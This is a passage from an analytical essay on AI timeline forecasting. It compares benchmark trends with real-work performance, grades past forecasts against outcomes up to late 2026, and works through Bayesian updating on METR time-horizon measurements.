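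A constant gap between benchmarks and real work pushes back the date in a forecast but doesn't overturn the forecast. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach any given task length on real work about a year later than on benchmarks if the gap is tenfold, and a year and a half later if it is 33-fold.

Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay much longer if it continued. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than in either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario. But the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks is evidence against a widening gap. On METR's usual curve, it corresponds to a near tripling of the horizon, or a doubling about every five months. That is slower than a doubling every 3.6 months but faster than the seven-month trend METR first reported in 2025.

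Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Agents may be getting better at half-succeeding on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, which would fit Naam's account and matter to any company that wants to leave them unsupervised. Researchers also tend to give agents harder work as they improve, so a flat success rate can hide progress. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. To tell these explanations apart, a company would have to test its old and new models on the same sample of real tasks.

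### Whether automated tasks add up to faster progress

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to an earlier step in the argument. Benjamin Todd had extended Anthropic's chart of automated tasks and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and could approach full automation by the end of the year. Narayanan replies that handing over tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are different things, and that one does not guarantee the next.

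Narayanan's main example is software. A year earlier, many people expected software companies' output to grow enormously once AI wrote nearly all their code. Many teams now work this way, but he finds that they release software only moderately faster, with no clear improvement for users. He expects the same in research. People can give AI the tasks they understand well enough to specify, but they still have to do the work between those tasks, such as noticing that the original question was the wrong one.

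He also worries that individual researchers can produce more while their field advances more slowly. If everyone relies on the same few models, their ideas may become more alike. People see the extra papers and experiments right away, but may need years to tell how much that work contributed.

METR's assessment partly answers this objection because it measured how fast the models improved as well as how many tasks AI performed. If Anthropic's index really rose twice as fast, the change went beyond how much code the company produced. But the index consists of well-specified tasks, the kind Narayanan expects AI to take over, so it can't show whether AI is also improving at the work between those tasks.

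In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They think the timing of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital, for example, has to settle who is responsible for an AI's mistakes and retrain its staff before it can reorganise its work around even a very capable model.

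This forecast is mainly about AI's effects, so it conflicts only partly with the AI Futures Project's dates. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 while most workplaces still looked much as they did in 2026. The two sides disagree more about what would happen next. Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to soon produce AI that can do all white-collar work. Narayanan expects people to remain necessary, and to slow the process down, even after AI can do every task that anyone can specify.

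## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can settle that disagreement before a company has automated its research. But many narrower forecasts have reached their target dates since 2021, and several groups have checked them. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores, and he published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a larger tournament from 2022. Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had collected from its followers. The table adds forecasts from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the expert panel, *AI 2027* and two company leaders. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of income, scaled up to a year.

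| Question | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MMLU score by June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | August 2021 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| AI wins gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
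| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Surveyed AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | Expert panel | 2025 | 10% chance | Happened in 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
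| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath nearly solved by the end of 2030 | Expert panel | 2025 | 23% of experts expected it | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
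| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | 2024 | Yes | No |
| AI writes 90% of code by the end of 2025 | Dario Amodei | March 2025 | Yes | No |

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

MATH is a set of competition problems on which most people would score below 50%. When Steinhardt's contest began, the best model scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, and the 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt. Google published a result of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the first round. If Google had published a day later, the best score for that round would still have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

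The longer forecasts were too low even without that coincidence. Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety team to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and 50.3% was already around their 75th percentile. Metaculus settled a question from Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, at 94.8% at the start of 2025. The contest's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made some forecasts look worse, but Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Progress was slower than expected on only one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether a model can still recognise images altered to fool it.

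Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within what he expected. Metaculus did about as well. The paid forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt had calculated was already possible by combining two published methods. GPT-4 scored 86%.

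The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Four of these concern AI: the olympiad, MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% probability, and experts had given them 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply sceptical of new technology. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

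People who had thought hard about AI also considered the olympiad result unlikely. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning a gold medal and Paul Christiano gave it about half that, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer.

### Unsolved mathematics

The surveyed researchers' date of 2054 was 28 years too late. Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and hundreds of other important open problems by October. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes the proof of another Millennium Prize Problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician, Levent Alpöge, found the proof with Claude and released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities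 certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The 2054 date was already odd when researchers gave it. A year earlier, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues had given a 50% chance that machines would do every task, including proving theorems, by 2047. The two surveys had different respondents and the dates were calculated differently, but the mismatch suggests that many people answered the mathematics question without relating it to their other views.

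More practised forecasters did not expect it either. The panel's question set a lower bar, requiring only substantial help from AI, but the median expert still gave only a 10% chance by 2027. Todd gave 7%. He had expected AI to have much more trouble coming up with new ideas than solving difficult problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

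Todd's other forecasts for the panel were more optimistic than most, but several were still too low. In August 2025 he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a contest programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 53% by the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, three quarters of superforecasters predicted 60% or less for 2030.

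Todd attributes part of his error to misreading low scores. If scores grow exponentially at first, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

His forecast for the 80% time horizon held up better. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, well above the medians the Forecasting Research Institute reports for its panel. METR's November results are consistent with his figure, though they come from harder tasks than the panel had in mind.

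These misses should not count as separate evidence against the forecasters. Mathematics and contest programming both suit reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who underestimated that one method would have been wrong on all of these questions.

### Short and long timelines in 2025

Forecasts for a single year were more accurate. The 421 people in AI Digest's survey were close on most of the five benchmarks. Their largest error was on a set of cybersecurity contests, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. Their nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. The median forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. The Epoch AI researcher who scored the survey had also guessed too high, predicting in May 2025 that the FrontierMath score would clearly pass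 50%.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The early group's average score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, and the later group's was +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time.

The survey had few sceptics, so that result does not mean that sceptics and enthusiasts predict equally well. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so about four-fifths of the group with later timelines still expected it within 15 years. People can also agree about future benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that transformative AI is decades away, and he differs from Lifland mainly over how much benchmarks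 reveal about progress towards it.

The respondents did worst on revenue, which many underestimated. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many also assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. Those who gave a range were supposed to be 80% sure that it contained the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks. The respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

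### The pace of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project checks its AI 2027 scenario by comparing how fast each measure moved in reality and in the scenario. At a pace of 75%, a change that takes three months in the scenario takes four in reality. In early 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put the overall pace at about 65%.

That figure depends on how the group averaged the predictions. It first combined them within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, where events had been closer to the scenario. The group preferred the lower figure because it is less sure about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be.

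By August 2026 the group's estimate was 70% to 90%, and Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Some of the rise may come from the group removing older predictions from the comparison. The average also includes errors in both directions. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, and the race was closer. *AI 2027* put the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind at the end of 2025, but the group judged the real gap among American companies to be two months at most. The scenario also has China bringing its AI projects together under the state by mid-2026, which had not happened.

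The group calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. The most disputed part of the scenario, in which automated research leads to superintelligence within about a year, is still in the future.

### Company leaders, output and jobs

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the past 18 months of progress the most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders were the only group mostly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it took between six and eighteen months.

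Famous predictions did much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 the website had settled five of the 11 it follows, and only the olympiad gold medal had come true. The four that missed their deadlines were Musk's, Amodei's, Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary.

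The two verdicts differ partly because the website marks each forecast right or wrong at its deadline. It counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, while Todd treats it as only slightly too optimistic. The website also selects the most publicized predictions, which tend to be bold. Some of its decisions are also debatable. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent was generating revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million, so a more generous judge might have said that agents had joined the workforce.

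Forecasts have generally predicted large economic effects too early. Radiologists, for example, still have jobs. Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. But people started using AI at work somewhat faster than the panel had predicted. Most panellists thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

Company leaders and the panel also disagree about employment over the rest of the decade. According to Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who writes about technology, some leaders predicted unemployment of at least 10% to 20% by 2030, while the panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2%.

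### Which forecasts get scored first

A long-term forecast can be proved too slow at any time, but it can be proved too fast only at its deadline. The panel's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 has already turned out too low, while those leaders' unemployment forecasts for the same year can't be proved wrong until then. A comparison made in 2026 therefore contains too many underestimates. Questions about a score on a fixed date don't have this problem, and forecasters' record on them is more mixed. They were far too low on mathematics and exam questions in 2022, but missed in both directions in 2025.

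For AGI the bias runs the other way, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong, as Moravec's for 2010 and Musk's for 2025 were. Even when a forecast date passes without AGI, that may prove little. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so they thought it 90% likely that it would not.

Scorers also choose their own questions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions: 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That success rate is hard to compare with other forecasters' because anyone can raise theirs by making safer predictions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three of the eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided.

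A forecast can be hard to grade even when the forecaster has tried to be specific. One of Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 was about AI making a four-minute film with a somewhat coherent plot from a one-paragraph prompt. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra describes asking an AI model whether this had already happened, and its first answer was yes. When she asked for examples, she got only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

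How accurate the forecasts look also depends on when they are graded. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the 2016 survey of AI researchers "just right" overall on 32 milestones. By 2026, the same survey series' forecast date for solving a famous mathematics problem was clearly wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute used its 2022 tournament to test whether accuracy on short-term questions shows whose long-term views to trust. It found no significant relationship between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. More of the questions are due to be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

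## How much a new result should move a forecast

A forecaster's record on short-term questions is a poor guide to whether their AGI date is right, so people have to judge for themselves how far each new result should move their forecasts, and the answer can depend on what they already believed. Mowshowitz reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic moved many people to shorter timelines, although it agreed with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been telling the public. The assessment was a good reason to update for people who had dismissed the companies' figures as marketing, but it gave little reason to those who had believed them.

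### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two rival hypotheses, A and B, the odds on A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. When a result comes in, the odds change like this:

new odds = old odds × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

P(result | A) is the probability of the result if A is true. The likelihood ratio is this probability divided by the probability of the result under the other hypothesis. A ratio of 3 turns even odds into 3 to 1 in favor of A, or a 75% probability. If the result is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however impressive the result is.

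A result that everyone expected should move a forecast very little, but its absence can move it a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to AGI arriving before 2035 (hypothesis A) or later (hypothesis B). Because companies have already bought the chips, she thinks a record-breaking training run within the next year is 95% likely under A and 85% likely under B. If the run happens, the likelihood ratio is 95/85, or 1.12, and her probability for A rises from 50% to 53%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 5/15 and her probability falls to 25%.

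OpenAI's automated research intern is an example of expected news. OpenAI announced the goal a year ahead and judged by its own measurements that it had succeeded on time. A company that sets its own target and assesses its own results will probably announce success whether AGI is near or far, so the announcement alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The figures published with it could still be informative.

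One result can also move two beliefs by different amounts, as METR's assessment did for Davidson. Fast progress at Anthropic is much more likely if full automation of AI research is close, but only somewhat more likely if that automation will lead to runaway progress.

### A worked example

METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. Based on these estimates, a forecaster in early 2026 might have given even odds to two simplified hypotheses, a doubling time of seven months and one of four months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured 50% horizon of 4.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released 2.5 months later, had one of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

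- With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon should have reached 4.8 × 2^(2.5/7), or about 6.2 hours. With a four-month doubling time, it should have reached 4.8 × 2^(2.5/4), or about 7.4 hours.
- The forecaster assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is ln(66/5.3) / 3.92, or 0.64.
- The reading of 12 hours is ln(12/6.2) / 0.64, or 1.04 standard deviations, above the seven-month prediction. It is 0.75 above the four-month prediction.
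- The likelihood ratio is e^((1.04² − 0.75²) / 2), or about 1.3 in favour of four months.
- Even odds become 1.3 to 1, so the probability of the four-month doubling time rises from 50% to about 56%.

That is a small change for a result that surprised so many people. It is small because the two predictions were only 20% apart, while the measurement could have been off by a factor of two or more. Even if a hypothesis had predicted exactly 12 hours, the result would have favored it over the seven-month hypothesis by a ratio of only 1.7.

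The figure of 1.3 depends on how the forecaster treats the error. Twelve hours is much closer to the bottom of the interval than to the top, and both hypotheses predicted less than 12 hours, so she could reasonably use only the lower half. She could also widen the interval by 14%, the increase ErnestScribbler found after allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. METR reports a horizon of only 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 on tasks that were never public. But both models took the same tasks, so some errors affect both readings and cancel out. The last row assumes that this halves the error.

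| Treatment of the reading | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks only | 1.03 | 51% |
| Interval 14% wider | 1.2 | 55% |
| Whole interval | 1.3 | 56% |
| Lower half of the interval | 1.8 | 65% |
| Half the error | 2.8 | 74% |

None of these choices comes close to giving certainty. Waiting helps much more because the predictions diverge over time. The next table shows the results with the same measurement error if the later reading exactly matches the four-month prediction.

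| Time after Opus 4.5 | Seven-month prediction | Four-month prediction | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 6.2 hours | 7.4 hours | 1.04 | 51% |
| One year | 16 hours | 38 hours | 2.6 | 72% |
| Two years | 52 hours | 307 hours | 46 | 98% |

A trend across many models is therefore much better evidence than any single release. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which should have resolved most of the uncertainty that remained after the February reading.

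The question matters because the two doubling times lead to very different dates. Counting from 12 hours in February 2026:

| Length of task | Seven-month doubling time | Four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 27 months, spring 2028 | 15 months, spring 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 52 months, spring 2030 | 30 months, summer 2028 |

Raising the probability of a four-month doubling time from 50% to 56% brings the average date forward by only about three weeks for month-long tasks and six weeks for year-long ones. The measured level matters more. If agents really were at 12 hours instead of 6.2, they were almost a full doubling ahead of the seven-month trend, which brings every later date forward by nearly seven months on that trend and about three months on the four-month trend. So a forecaster who trusted the reading had good reason to expect month-long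 tasks sooner, but hardly any reason to change her mind about the speed of progress.

Both hypotheses also treat each doubling as an equal step, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, and outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easier range between 2023 and late 2024, which could explain some of the apparent acceleration in those years, but not the rise from one hour to twelve between February 2025 and February 2026, a doubling every 3.3 months.

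Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. Without such a unit, Lewis argues, people can't call a new model a big leap or a small step. The comparison above mostly avoids this problem because it only tests which hypothesis better predicted METR's readings. The problem does affect attempts to turn those readings into a date for AGI, which require knowing how much capability each further doubling represents.

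### Forecasts that share their evidence

Sarma and colleagues argue that the move to earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. If the three were independent, and each forecast had a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would turn even odds into 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If all three rest on the same evidence, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

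Forecasting methods can respond to the same events and still be independent, provided that an error in one wouldn't also affect the other. Their agreement is then informative, like that of two thermometers in the same room. One way to check for this independence is to ask which forecast dates would have to change if METR discovered a serious mistake in its task times.

Many forecasts rely on METR's measure. *AI Futures Model* uses it, and so do Ryan Greenblatt's calculations. According to Witkin, the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Some forecasts also share methods. METR (2026) describes a timelines model by one of its researchers as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's, so agreement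 between the two is closer to one forecast than to two.

The three methods that Sarma and colleagues list do better on this check. AI Impacts' respondents moved their HLMI date in October 2023, well before METR's chart existed. Cotra moved hers in 2022, mainly because she had reconsidered her assumptions. The Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020, and much of its fall happened by the end of 2022. So a single bad dataset can't explain the shift toward earlier dates.

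But these forecasters could still share a mistake in interpreting the evidence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 impressed both survey respondents and Metaculus users, and if people generally read too much into fluent answers, both groups would have changed their forecasts too much. Sarma and colleagues complain that forecasting draws on "a narrow set of methods and disciplinary perspectives" and want historians of technology and econometricians to contribute. The agreement is decent evidence that the change was not peculiar to one method, but it doesn't justify multiplying the forecasts together as if they were independent.

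### Results on tasks a program can check

Some forecasters expect AI skills to spread from coding to everything else, and others expect them to stay in coding. Both groups predict better coding scores, so those scores have a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two views. A decade of such results could leave the disagreement unchanged, and only results on work that is hard to score can shift it.

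Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes a few open-ended tests in METR's November update. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

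This is evidence against easy carry-over from coding to judgement, but its strength depends on how well people would have done. If METR's staff would also reject most evaluations designed by capable outsiders, a score of zero is not strong evidence. The test also covers only one point in time, and someone who expects judgement to follow coding two years later would also have predicted poor results in 2026. People who hold the two views would predict different results in the next few rounds of the same test, so repeating it will be more informative than the first attempt.

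### Revisions that keep going the same way

In the training-run example, the forecaster thought the run was 90% likely to happen. Her forecast ended at 53% if it did and 25% if it didn't. The weighted average, (90% × 53%) + (10% × 25%), is about 50%, which is where she began. For any result, the average of a forecaster's possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, should equal her current forecast, so if she already expects her probability to be higher next year, she should raise it today.

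A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that a forecaster has been reacting too little to new results. Cotra moved her dates earlier in 2022, and in March 2026 she published an article about having underestimated AI, with "(again)" in the title. Her January forecast shows how this can happen. She gave only a 20% chance of a time horizon above 40 hours by the end of 2026, though the faster trend, a four-month doubling time, would have produced about 47 hours starting from Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, METR published its 131-day doubling time.

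The argument applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2036, and need not hold exactly for medians. Good forecasters will also make many small moves in one direction and a few large ones in the other, as in the training-run example. Even if moves in either direction were equally likely, five in a row in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 16, so a short run proves little. When ten forecasters all move their forecasts earlier in the same spring because of the same two models, those moves count as one revision rather than ten.

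The revisions have not all gone the same way. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland mostly moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, which looks more like overreacting to a few months of news, or fixing mistakes in a model, than like steady under-reaction. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of a limited set of historical predictions, which found that people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked. This older habit also produced predictable revisions towards later dates, because someone who always answers "20 years" moves the date one year later every year.

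### Pauses and slowdowns

Most published forecasts assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI down. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and scaling will continue, but they note that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could stop either one. They want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different level of investment or a diplomatic agreement.

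A new result can change a forecaster's view of the technology a lot but barely move her overall forecast, because it can also change how likely she thinks a slowdown is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 10% likely. Her overall forecast is (90% × 50%) + (10% × 20%), or 47%. Then a company reports that AI has doubled its rate of progress. She raises the 50% to 60%, but the report also alarms governments, so she raises the chance of a slowdown from 10% to 30%. Her new overall forecast is (70% × 60%) + (30% × 20%), or 48%.

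The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 need to state that they assume no slowdown. If governments impose a pause and there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, that will not show that the forecast of the technology was wrong. The forecasters could defend their work more easily if they also published a date that accounts for how likely they think a slowdown is.

A shortage of computing power needs separate treatment because its effects are delayed. It matters little for a forecast of 2027, when companies will mostly be using chips and data centres they have already ordered, but it matters a great deal for forecasts of the late 2030s.

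### Capability and deployment

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages: the system exists, usually inside the company that built it; people use it widely; and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

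Evidence about one stage can be nearly worthless for forecasting another. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and large effects on jobs in the 2030s would predict low unemployment through 2028, and so would someone who expects AGI in 2045. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so low unemployment should not change either person's forecast of when AGI will arrive. But it should count heavily against the forecast of someone who expected both AGI and mass unemployment in 2028. Similarly, a new record on a coding benchmark is weak evidence about when hospitals will reorganise.

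When a forecaster gives a single "AGI date", readers can't tell which of these stages it refers to, so they don't know which news should change it. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. They would let policies on jobs and training wait for measured economic effects.

### What would favour long timelines or short ones

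The best evidence for people who expect AGI to take decades comes from records of real work, such as the short horizons Naam found inside OpenAI and Google, which have every reason to use agents well. On this view, AI companies have trained their models heavily on tasks a program can score, and the rest of research consists of choosing problems, noticing bad questions and interpreting confusing results. Extra chips may explain part of Anthropic's recent speed, and an AI that had automated AI research would still have thousands of other kinds of work to learn.

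The strongest argument for short timelines requires AI to succeed only at AI research, and at only one company. AI research involves a lot of code and many experiments with measurable results, so it suits current training methods better than most jobs do. If the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work stays constant, it only delays the date. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. She does not present this as her forecast, and METR's assessment is weaker evidence to outsiders because parts of it are redacted. But the doubts would have to be very strong to rule out advanced AI arriving in the next few years.

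The two sides do disagree about things that someone could measure by the end of 2027:

| Measurement | Expected on short timelines | Expected on long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new models on the same sample of a company's real research tasks | Horizons grow about as fast as on benchmarks | Horizons grow much more slowly, and the gap widens |
| METR's tests of judgement, repeated with new models | Researchers start to find AI-designed evaluations useful | Little change while coding scores keep rising |
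| Rate of improvement at a company whose computing power for experiments grows only at its usual pace | Stays at double the old rate or rises further | Falls back towards the old rate |
| Willingness of AI researchers to give up colleagues or chips to keep the newest models | Rises steeply with each generation | Rises slowly |

Sarma and colleagues also wrote in early 2026 that the assumptions behind longer timelines would need revising if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. Agents have arguably met the first condition, but mainly on projects where they can test their own work, and it's unclear from the wording whether those count. The second is further off, at least by Anthropic's August figure of 26%. Both sides expect AI to take over more of the tasks that people can specify, so crossing 50%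 would be stronger evidence if Anthropic also showed that its models were improving faster as a result.
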